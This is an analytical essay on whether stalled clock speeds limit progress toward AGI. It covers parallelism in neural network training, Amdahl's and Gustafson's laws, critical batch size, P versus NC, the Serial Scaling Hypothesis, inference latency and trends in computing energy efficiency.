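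The two versions of the H100 show a similar effect in a real product. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100 Full Specs* lists the plug-in card at 350 watts, half the power of the larger model. It has 14% fewer processing blocks and an 11% slower clock, yet it keeps 76% of the 16-bit speed. Two cards therefore do about 50% more than one of the larger chips for the same 700 watts. (Their memory differs too, so the clock doesn't explain all of this.)

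Two slow cores take up twice the silicon of one fast core, so using them raises work per watt but lowers work per dollar spent on chips. A developer short of power will therefore want slower clocks than one short of chips. The efficiency gain is also limited, because the voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage and because leakage, which the formula leaves out, continues at any clock speed.

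### What the reply assumes

The reply only works if developers can divide AI's work among many processors. A program can use all of the H100's 33,792 operations per cycle only if it has that many pieces of arithmetic ready at the same moment. The H100 is slower than the Pentium 4 at a long chain of whole-number additions in which each addition needs the result of the one before. The Pentium 4 had a circuit that could do two such additions per clock cycle, or about 6 billion a second. An H100 would do only 2 billion a second even if it finished one every cycle. On this task the 2002 chip is at least three times as fast as the 2022 chip, and buying more H100s would not close the gap.

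The argument also depends on work per dollar and per watt continuing to rise, or having already risen far enough. Moravec was confident about this because earlier warnings had been wrong. Engineers wrote in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their limits, and major newspapers and magazines carried similar warnings in 1996. Progress had sped up after the first round of warnings, and he expected the same after the second. But heat was among the problems he listed for both rounds, and within a decade it stopped the rise in clock speeds.

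Heat matters for the reply as well, since the failure of Dennard scaling also slowed the growth of work per joule. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to CV². When voltage fell along with size, each new generation cut this to

(C/k) × (V/k)² = CV²/k³

and with the voltage stuck it is only

(C/k) × V² = CV²/k

With k at 1.4, the saving per generation drops from a factor of 2.7 to 1.4. Anyone who makes the reply therefore can't treat the clock-speed stall as unrelated to efficiency.

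Chip designers have made up some of the difference by specializing. Moravec gives the early example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its special chips examined chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could, while its own general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS. The H100's tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic are also forms of specialization. The gains are large, but designers can't repeat them indefinitely. For example, after going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8, they have few bits left to remove.

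Finally, the reply depends on the assumption that more computation makes AI more capable. But in the 1970s Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, no one can use clock speeds or prices to predict when AGI will arrive.

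Moravec answered with examples from thirty years of computer vision. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS, and he expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Text recognition also improved as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, programs read most printed text using hand-coded rules, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This is decent evidence that some abilities require faster hardware. But the programs also improved over those thirty years, so the examples can't show how much of the progress more computing power would have brought by itself.

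## Can AI's work be divided among many processors?

The IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the classic reason to doubt that many processors can share a job efficiently. Amdahl (1967) reported that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions computers ran had been "housekeeping", or data management, which seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. So even if the rest of the work took no time, a program would run only five to seven times faster.

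### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's answer

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here S is the speedup, N is the number of processors, and p is the fraction of a job's original running time spent on work they can share. If the job took one hour on one processor, then on N processors the serial part still takes 1 − p hours and the divisible part takes p/N hours.

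If 95% of a job can be divided among processors, 20 processors run it about 10 times faster than one does, and 1,000 run it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% must run serially and still takes a twentieth of the original time.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a bigger machine this way. They usually give it a bigger problem and let it run for as long as before. His group at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three kinds of physics simulation. If s is the share of the parallel machine's time that goes on serial work, then

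scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × N

With s at 0.8%, this gives 1,016.

The Sandia group did not disprove Amdahl's law, although *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) reports that newspapers suggested it had. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson calculated the serial share as a fraction of the running time on the parallel machine. One processor would need 1,016 times as long for the enlarged problem, so the same serial work would be 0.0008% of its time. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016.

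Gustafson's answer therefore works if the serial part of a job stays about the same size while the rest grows. AI labs behave like his users, since they mostly use extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. Whether the serial part stays small depends on how training works.

### Why neural networks suit parallel hardware

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, where most of the work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). If A and B are matrices, the entry in row i and column j of their product is

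c_ij = a_i1 × b_1j + a_i2 × b_2j + … + a_iK × b_Kj

No entry depends on any other, so processors can compute all of them at the same time. Several processors can share one entry if each adds up part of the sum and they then combine their results.

Training a large language model involves a very large number of independent sums. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that in a typical multiplication during the training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, a single GPU computed about 12.6 million sums, each with 12,288 products. The GPU needed about a millisecond to compute them all, and the training run used 4,096 GPUs at once.

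Layers and training steps still have to run in order, because each layer uses the previous layer's output and each training step starts from the model as adjusted by the previous one. In each step, the model first makes predictions for a batch of text (the forward pass). A calculation back through the layers (the backward pass) then gives the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Finally, a rule called an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters.

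### How developers divide the training

In data parallelism, every GPU or group of GPUs has its own copy of the model:

1. Each copy receives a different part of the batch and computes the gradient for that part.
2. The GPUs average their gradients over the network.
3. Every copy makes the same adjustment to its parameters.

If copies of a model on several GPUs each process an equal share of a batch and then average their gradients, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one GPU had processed the whole batch, because the gradient of a batch is the average over its examples. In every step, each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter.

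Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among GPUs. Each GPU stores one block of a layer's parameters and multiplies it by the matching part of the input. The results are often partial sums, which the GPUs must add together before continuing. They therefore communicate within every layer, not just once per step, and need very fast links to do so.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few consecutive layers. When a GPU finishes its layers, it sends the results to the next GPU in line. If the whole batch moved through together, only one GPU would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces, called microbatches, and send them in one after another. With N GPUs in the line,

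idle share of time = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

A pipeline of eight GPUs is idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 11% of the time with 56. Newer schedules fill the gaps with parts of the backward pass that can be delayed without holding up other work, and can remove the idle time completely. But no schedule shortens the path of a single microbatch through the layers, so pipelining improves throughput but not latency.

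Some models also contain many "experts" in each layer and send each token to only one or a few of them. Developers can then place the experts on different GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that large clusters work best when they combine all these methods, since relying on any single one means moving more data. But data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, so its size limits how far they can go.

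### How large a batch can be

Labs can make the batch as large as they like, but beyond some size, a larger one hardly helps. A batch estimates the gradient, much as a poll estimates public opinion. Going from 100 respondents to 1,000 makes a poll much more accurate, but going from 100,000 to a million makes little difference.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let S be the number of steps a model needs to reach a given performance, and E the number of training examples it processes on the way. S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values of each. Then

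(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E is just the batch size B times S, the formula can also be written as

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

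Until the batch reaches the critical size, enlarging it saves a lot of time for little extra computing. Beyond that, the extra computing is large relative to the time saved. Going from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much computing. As in Amdahl's law, adding processors can't reduce the number of steps below a minimum, S_min.

In tests on eight tasks, the largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of time steps for programs that played the video game Dota 2. This limit also grew as a model improved. Training can therefore be divided among more processors when the problem is harder or the model is better.

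The idea of a critical batch size has held up better than the 2018 method of calculating it. McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical size from how much the gradient varies between examples, using a simplification they called unrealistic. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly. They continued training partly trained versions of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using different batch sizes, and looked for the size above which results got worse. The old estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. During training, the critical size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. When they retrained the smaller model with a batch that grew during training, it did slightly better than the original in 43% fewer steps.

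The formula has another flaw. By its logic a batch of one is always the most economical with data, as Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out. With AdamW, a widely used optimizer, the best batch size actually grows with the amount of training data. Schaipp proposed a different formula for a model's error:

error = constant + A/parameters^α + B/batch size^β + C/steps^γ

If the amount of data is fixed, a bigger batch means fewer steps, so the best batch size is a compromise between the last two terms. The formula, fitted to 246 training results, predicts the best batch size well but is less accurate about the error when the amount of data is very large or very small.

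How fast does the serial part of training grow, then? Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly on the size of the model. In the form that *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses, their result is

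critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. For a billion tokens this gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens and about 2,600 steps. For 152 billion tokens, it gives a batch of 4.1 million and about 37,000 steps. The data grew 152-fold and the number of steps 14-fold. (With Schaipp's formula for the best batch size, the steps would grow about 9-fold.)

Gustafson's assumption doesn't quite hold for AI, because the serial part of training grows with the problem, though much more slowly. It may grow faster in very long runs if the critical batch size levels off, as it did in the OLMo models.

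Better optimizers can raise the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that the Muon optimizer clearly beat AdamW with large batches, provided the batch started small and grew early in training. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers and found that the best one for batches of up to a million tokens ranked third at two million.

They also looked at why large batches do worse. When they made the batch 16 times larger partway through a run, the model fell behind one that had kept the small batch. The model's parameters could change in about 85 million directions. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 directions where the error curves most sharply removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap over the next stretch of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions removed almost none of it. Much of the disadvantage of large batches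 may therefore come from a tiny fraction of the directions, which makes it more likely that better methods can reduce it.

### When communication takes over

Even with a well-chosen batch, a training step can't be faster than its chain of multiplications and messages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this to estimate the largest possible training run. They allow 9 microseconds for one matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it, however many GPUs share the work. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of these in sequence per step, two per block in each direction. One step then takes at least

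400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

and three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees about 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, that suits a model with one twentieth as many parameters, or 440 trillion. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to

6 × (4.4 × 10^14) × (8.8 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Under these assumptions, no number of GPUs could finish a larger run in three months.

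Efficiency drops well before that. With H100s and ordinary network links, the GPUs start to spend much of their time waiting for data at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest training run of 2024. Training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil worked, wrote in its summary *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* that labs might reach these limits in about three years.

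These limits are very uncertain because they depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as the 1/6 power of training compute. If it grows as the 0.33 power, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported, training stays efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, more than 100,000 times further.

The newer measurements fall in between. When labs scale up a model and its data together, the data grows roughly as the square root of compute. Zhang and colleagues' result then implies a power of about 0.24, and Schaipp's about 0.28. That suggests the drop in efficiency comes later than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, although both results come from far smaller runs.

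Cost would probably limit the size of a training run before latency does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the latency limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP and estimated that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030.

Labs can't escape the limit by training for longer. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, bigger runs will need more chips working at once. Developers have already spread some runs, including those for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, over several computing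 clusters.

### The argument from the brain

The evidence so far concerns today's methods. The brain's slow neurons show that general intelligence doesn't need fast parts, and the brain also shows how much a short chain of steps can do. In one second a signal can pass through a few hundred neurons at most, yet in that time a person can recognize a face or understand a short sentence. The brain does this with tens of billions of neurons working at once, so a highly parallel way of doing these things must exist.

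The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which is about the peak of a single H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. (Moravec's estimate was about a tenth of that.)

Brains also learn at this speed. If a neuron fires 300 times a second, a chain of firings over twenty years has about 190 billion steps. A GPU cluster that takes 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication could do almost 900 billion of them in a row in three months. A multiplication isn't the same as a firing, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that GPUs do sequential steps too slowly to learn what a person learns growing up.

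However, the argument shows only that a parallel method exists, not that anyone can find it without a long serial search.

### Did evolution need the serial time?

Two people argued over whether AI's work can be divided among many processors in an online discussion of AI risk. One, who was sceptical about how much computing AI will have, thought forecasters were ignoring the failure of Dennard scaling and the slowing of Moore's law. Once chips stop improving, more money buys only more chips, not better ones, and Amdahl's law limits how much the extra chips can speed up the work.

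One argument that AI's work can be divided is that brains, still the only things with general intelligence, are far more parallel than any processor. A serial machine can also run any parallel method by doing the parts in turn, whereas a serial method often can't be split among parallel processors. But running the parts in turn would be slow. A single core doing 6 billion operations a second would need nearly two days to do one second of the brain's work, if that work takes 10^15 operations, so AI would need parallel hardware anyway.

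The sceptic argued that the slowdown matters a great deal unless one already has strong reasons to expect easily parallel methods to reach AGI. The sceptic didn't claim that all intelligence requires a long chain of steps, but many kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, seemed hard to divide. The sceptic also considered the brain a misleading example because it resembles a finished model, whereas the training that produced it was evolution, which was very serial.

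The reply to the point about reinforcement learning was that animals also learn by trial and error, using parallel brains. More direct evidence comes from the Dota 2 programs that McCandlish and colleagues describe, which learned by reinforcement from tens of thousands of simultaneous games, although each game still had to be played move by move.

On evolution, the second person answered that brains also do their own training, since they keep learning throughout life, and that little of what an adult knows is inborn. The sceptic objected that describing a brain's wiring would take far more information than anyone learns in a lifetime, and that the length of a description doesn't limit the amount of computing needed to find it. The second person replied that whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which is small.

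The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each take up 750 megabytes, less than many phone apps. But the sceptic is right that a short description can be very hard to find, just as a short password can take years to guess. The genome's small size therefore can't show that evolution's long search was unnecessary.

A better answer is that AI developers don't have to repeat that search. Evolution gets very little information from each organism, mainly how many offspring it leaves, while a gradient shows how to adjust every one of a model's billions of parameters at each training step. Language models also start from text people have already written. Evolution was also partly parallel. Generations had to follow one another, but millions of organisms lived at the same time within each generation, much like the examples in a batch.

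The sceptic's condition was reasonable, and there is now much stronger evidence that methods that are easy to run in parallel can achieve a lot. Someone in a separate discussion pointed out that developers can also change their designs when they run into Amdahl's law. Recurrent networks, the usual choice for text before the transformer, had to process a passage one token at a time, even in training. A transformer can train on all the tokens at once because the whole text is already available, but it still has to generate new text one token at a time.

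## What must still be done one step at a time

A transformer has to generate text one token at a time, and many other tasks also have steps that depend on the ones before. To find out where a billiard ball goes after its tenth collision, you need to know where it went after the ninth. The clock-speed argument is strongest for these tasks, because extra processors can't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order.

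Whether the stall in clock speeds means AGI is far off depends on how much work must be done one step at a time, and on whether each step is slow because of clock speed.

### P and NC

P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NC is the class of problems that many processors working together can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of log n. The number of processors can grow no faster than some power of n.

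Adding up a million numbers is in NC. One processor needs 999,999 additions in a row, but half a million processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Matrix multiplication is in NC for the same reason.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. It is not known whether P contains anything else. The most likely candidates are the P-complete problems, which are the hardest in P to divide among processors. If any one of them were in NC, all of P would be. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the final output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method goes through the gates in order, and nobody has found a general way to skip far ahead.

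Most computer scientists believe that P and NC differ, but nobody seems to have proved it, even in 2026, when AI settled many old problems in the field. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. A proof that P and NC differ may be far off. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that nobody had yet shown for any explicit function that circuits of depth log n need more than a constant multiple of n gates. Separating P from NC this way would require showing that shallow circuits for some problem in P need more gates than any power of n.

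Fortnow's post also shows that a problem isn't necessarily serial just because the usual method for solving it is. The usual way to compute a determinant, a number that summarizes a square matrix, is to clear the matrix one column at a time, finishing each column before starting the next. But a circuit of moderate size can compute the determinant of an n-by-n matrix in a depth of about (log n)².

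### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply these classes to AI. They call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC, which is another name for NC, and inherently serial if it doesn't. Their hypothesis is that for many important problems, more parallel computing is not enough, and progress requires more steps in sequence. They list four kinds of problem that they think are inherently serial:

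- predicting cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed local rule
- predicting the motion of many interacting bodies
- making a series of decisions to earn the largest reward
- answering mathematical questions

The case for the first two is that such systems can imitate a computer. Rule 110, a cellular automaton with only eight update rules, can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for every problem in P. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can also carry out any computation.

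The argument that mathematical questions are inherently serial is weaker. A school word problem resembles the circuit value problem because its quantities are calculated from one another, but "inherently serial" describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A typical school problem has fewer than ten steps, which any computer can do quickly in sequence.

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about decisions in an artificial game. The player sees two circuits of AND and OR gates and commits to one by choosing a gate in it. The player then chooses more gates from that circuit. If every chosen gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it is zero. A good player therefore has to judge which circuit has 1s at greater depth.

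If a parallel method always earned at least a tenth of the best possible reward, we could use it to estimate roughly how deep the 1s go in a circuit. We would offer it the circuit against simple chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at once, and see where its choice switched. But Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that computing even a rough estimate is P-complete. So if P and NC differ, every parallel method does arbitrarily badly in some version of the game.

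The proof is sound, but the game exists to make it work, and nobody knows how many real decisions are like it. Liu and colleagues state two limitations of their argument themselves. It concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice. And a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough. (The theorem rules out good approximations too, but only for its own game.)

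They also mention a way around the theorem. A long serial search can find a good strategy once, and a developer may then be able to compress it into a form that runs quickly. A chess player does something like this when years of practice let them see a good move at a glance.

### Why a transformer needs to write things down

A transformer with 96 layers does 96 steps in a row for each token, however hard the question is. Each step is very wide, with billions of operations at once, but the number of steps stays the same. In training, the model can process a text of 32,768 tokens in those same 96 steps. Generating a text of that length takes

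32,768 × 96 = 3,145,728 steps

because each token has to wait for the one before.

A fixed number of steps is a real limitation. Suppose the task is to read a list of shuffles of five cups and say where each cup ends up. Processors can combine the shuffles in pairs, so 1,000 shuffles take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a transformer that must answer immediately has the same number of layers for any list, so it should fail once the list is long enough. This conclusion rests on a conjecture that is widely believed but unproved. A far wider network could avoid the problem by more or less memorizing the answers, but its width would have to grow exponentially with the length of the list.

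Writing out its reasoning gives a model more steps in sequence. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so later passes through the layers can build on earlier results. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a 96-layer model can do up to 960,000 steps in sequence. Theorists have proved that a transformer allowed to write enough intermediate tokens can solve any problem in P. A recurrent network gets extra steps without writing, by carrying an internal state from token to token, but this also makes its training hard to divide among processors.

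Diffusion models may not escape this trade-off, even though they start from noise and refine the whole output at once over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that those rounds add only a constant amount of serial depth, no matter how many there are, if the model has learned its task well and the variety of possible answers doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the problem. Because of these conditions, the theorem doesn't settle what diffusion can do with long texts.

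### One long chain or many short ones

If the hypothesis matters in practice, one long chain of reasoning should beat many short ones that use the same total computation. Liu and colleagues cite results that suggest it does. In experiments on four mathematics benchmarks, longer reasoning did better than a majority vote among shorter attempts with the same total number of tokens. A simulated humanoid robot also learned to move better when its network was made twice as deep than when it was made 16 times as wide.

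*EconProver* (2025) found a similar pattern in systems that write formal mathematical proofs. Longer reasoning helped modestly on moderately hard problems but a lot on Olympiad problems. Going from 8 to 32 separate attempts improved results by 6.1%, but quadrupling the computing again, to 128 attempts, added just 0.6%.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measured how much a Gemini model wrote before giving its plan for a puzzle. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest possible plan, whether that plan was short or long. When it failed, the length of its reasoning was often near the upper end of the range. The paper takes this as support for the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. The result is consistent with the hypothesis, but it shows only how one model solved the puzzles and doesn't rule out a faster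 method.

*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) tested the limit on steps more directly. It gave networks small computer programs in which an instruction could jump forward over others, so the only way to tell whether a line would run was to follow the program up to that point. Transformers broke down as the chain of dependent steps got longer, and so did Mamba, a design that reads text in order but trains in parallel. A single-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network from the 1990s, handled considerably longer chains. Written-out reasoning can make up for some of this, but Keiblinger argues that an agent still has to keep track of a long stream of observations before it can decide what to write.

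*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews methods in which a model revises its own earlier answers, and reports that they often bring no benefit with off-the-shelf models. The models tend to get stuck and repeat themselves. This is still compatible with the mathematics results, since a model can write a new answer after an old one without building on it. Some problems require extra steps, but the steps only help a model that has learned to use them.

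### What sets the speed of each step

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 GB. To produce a token, a chip has to read all of these weights from memory. An H100 reads its main memory at 3.35 trillion bytes a second (3.35 TB/s), so for one user on one chip the limit is

3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

or about 21 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes far less time. At two operations per parameter, a token needs 140 billion operations, which the H100 can do in 0.14 milliseconds at its peak 16-bit speed. Its arithmetic circuits therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their clock speed would save 0.07 milliseconds out of 21.

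Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use it for every user's next token. By these figures, about 150 people could share the chip before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights, though in practice each person's conversation also takes up memory. Sharing makes tokens much cheaper but doesn't make anyone's answer arrive sooner.

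Dividing the model among several chips does make answers arrive sooner, up to a point. Eight H100s that each hold an eighth of the weights can read them in 2.6 milliseconds, which would allow about 380 tokens a second. But the chips also have to exchange results within every layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's allowance of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its communication gives a rough limit for a model with 100 blocks of layers:

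200 × 9 microseconds = 1.8 milliseconds per token

or about 560 tokens a second, however many GPUs share the work.

Companies have since gone well past that speed. In May 2025 Nvidia reported more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user on Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, with eight of its Blackwell GPUs. Part of the gain came from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking is quick because the text is already there, as it is in training. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it would otherwise take to produce one.

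Later that month Cerebras reported about 2,500 tokens a second on the same model. Its chip is the size of a dinner plate and holds weights in on-chip memory, which it can read thousands of times faster than an H100 can read its main memory. In February 2026 the startup Taalas announced about 17,000 tokens a second on a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, by building the weights into the chip's circuits.

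None of these gains needed a much faster clock. Liu and colleagues call for hardware with high clock rates as well as less movement of data, but their example is Cerebras's machine, which they praise for its memory bandwidth. Speculative decoding also shows that fewer steps may have to be done in sequence than it seems. Much of a text is predictable enough for a weaker model to guess, so the large model has to work out only the remaining tokens in order.

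### Does a fast clock mean fast thinking?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from clock speeds. They expect AI to think millions of times faster than people because a chip's clock ticks about ten million times as often as a typical neuron fires. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that this is a mistake, and its author says in the comments that Yudkowsky made a version of it in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

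The essay points out that a GPU does nothing useful in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes around 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two such multiplications in each then needs

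200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

per token, which is 50 tokens a second.

Fifty tokens a second is close to the figure from memory bandwidth, but it isn't a hard limit either. If each multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the same calculation would give about 1,100 tokens a second. Fifty is roughly what a provider could offer while using its GPUs efficiently, and customers who want more speed can pay for less efficient use.

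The author prefers to compare total computing power. The brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second would be enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. So, in the author's view, such models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more at once.

One commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, replied that the limit comes from sharing circuits. A GPU uses the same multipliers for one part of the network after another. A machine with a separate multiplier for every connection could run a brain-like network about a million times faster than the brain, at the cost of some 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 for a model with 175 billion weights. (The true figure is more than twice that, because the engineer counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation.)

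The author objected that the speed of light would slow such a machine. A chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and signals would take so long to cross it that its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. Thousands of chips could each handle part of a layer and pass results along by light. But the engineer conceded that slower machines with shared circuits earn more from the same silicon. Taalas's chip is a small step toward the engineer's design, and it suggests that large gains in serial speed are possible if designers give up flexibility.

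Another commenter accepted that comparing clock ticks with neurons is wrong, but still expected future AI to work 10 to 100 times faster than a person at jobs like founding a company, wherever it doesn't have to wait for others. Someone else noted that 50 tokens a second is already about 18,000 lines of code an hour, over 100 times what a programmer usually writes. The author replied that quality matters as well as speed, since larger models take longer per token and random text could be generated even faster.

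This seems right about the models of the time, but it doesn't count against the prediction. Once an AI can do a job as well as a person, comparing their speeds makes sense, and 50 tokens a second is fast by human standards.

A commenter used the example of designing an engine to argue that faster thinking would not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose an AI does ten years of design work in a day, but building the prototypes still takes a month and testing them takes another. If the engine needs ten rounds, the project takes about 20 months. People who spent ten years on each round would need a century, so the AI is about 60 times faster overall, even though it thinks thousands of times faster. Others replied that a fast thinker would choose projects with quick experiments and replace some tests with better simulations. Both sides agreed that physical steps would limit the speed of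 research at some point.

### A later AGI, or a slower one?

Problems outside NC are as much of an obstacle for people as for machines. A person can't predict the hundredth collision of a set of billiard balls without working through the first 99, and usually can't do it at all. AGI only has to match people, so inherently serial problems keep AI below that level only if it takes steps more slowly than a person or needs many more of them. A model that uses 47 tokens for each step of a plan isn't slow compared with a person working one out. It completes about one step a second at 50 tokens a second, and more than 50 steps a second at 2,500.

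Serial work is more likely to delay AGI through training, especially reinforcement learning on long tasks. The system has to finish an attempt before it can find out how well it did. Liu and colleagues point out that running many attempts at once makes the estimate of a strategy's value less noisy but doesn't shorten any attempt. Each round of attempts should also use what the system learned from the previous round.

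Suppose a model writes a million tokens in each attempt. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt takes 5.6 hours, and 1,000 rounds take

1,000 × 20,000 seconds ≈ 230 days

however many chips the developer has. At 1,000 tokens a second it would be 12 days. Developers can also save time by judging partial results instead of waiting for the end, at some cost in accuracy, or by starting to update the model before the slowest attempts have finished.

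Making training more serial can also improve the result, even though each step takes longer. Keiblinger trained a recurrent model on reconstructed programming sessions, and the time per training step grew in proportion to session length. Runs with longer sessions had higher error at first but eventually reached a lower error than runs with shorter sessions in the same total time.

These delays last weeks or months, and faster memory or better methods can shorten them. The delay is much longer when the task itself is slow. If an AI needed 1,000 successive month-long attempts to learn to run a business, it would take 83 years, and a processor a thousand times faster would hardly change that. People learn such jobs from far fewer attempts, with help from shorter tasks and other people's experience. How long AI would need therefore depends mostly on whether it can learn that way too, which has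 little to do with clock speed.

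## Is work per dollar and per watt still rising?

Work per dollar and work per watt are both still rising, but more slowly than in the decades before 2000. For AI chips, the rate depends heavily on what counts as work, because most of their gains came from specialized circuits and arithmetic with less precise numbers. Designers can't repeat some of those changes.

### Work per joule

Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years over the long run, a trend now known as Koomey's law. For the years after 2000, Koomey put the doubling time at 2.6 years, and AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 showed almost the same trend. Efficiency grows about 83-fold in a decade at the older rate and about 14-fold at the newer one.

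Gains in energy efficiency have slowed less than the failure of Dennard scaling alone would imply. Each new generation of smaller transistors used to cut the energy of each switch by a factor of 2.7, but later generations cut it by a factor of only 1.4. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every 1.4 years at the earlier rate and every 4.1 years at the later one. It actually doubled every 2.6 years, so designers must have found other savings.

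Koomey also argued that efficiency at full load matters little for most computers, which sit idle much of the time, and that efficiency in typical use had improved faster. The faster improvement extends laptop battery life, but it doesn't help an AI company that keeps its chips busy day and night.

Supercomputers run at full load. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the energy efficiency of the best ones doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Supercomputer speed doubled every 1.85 years, so part of the extra speed came from using more power.

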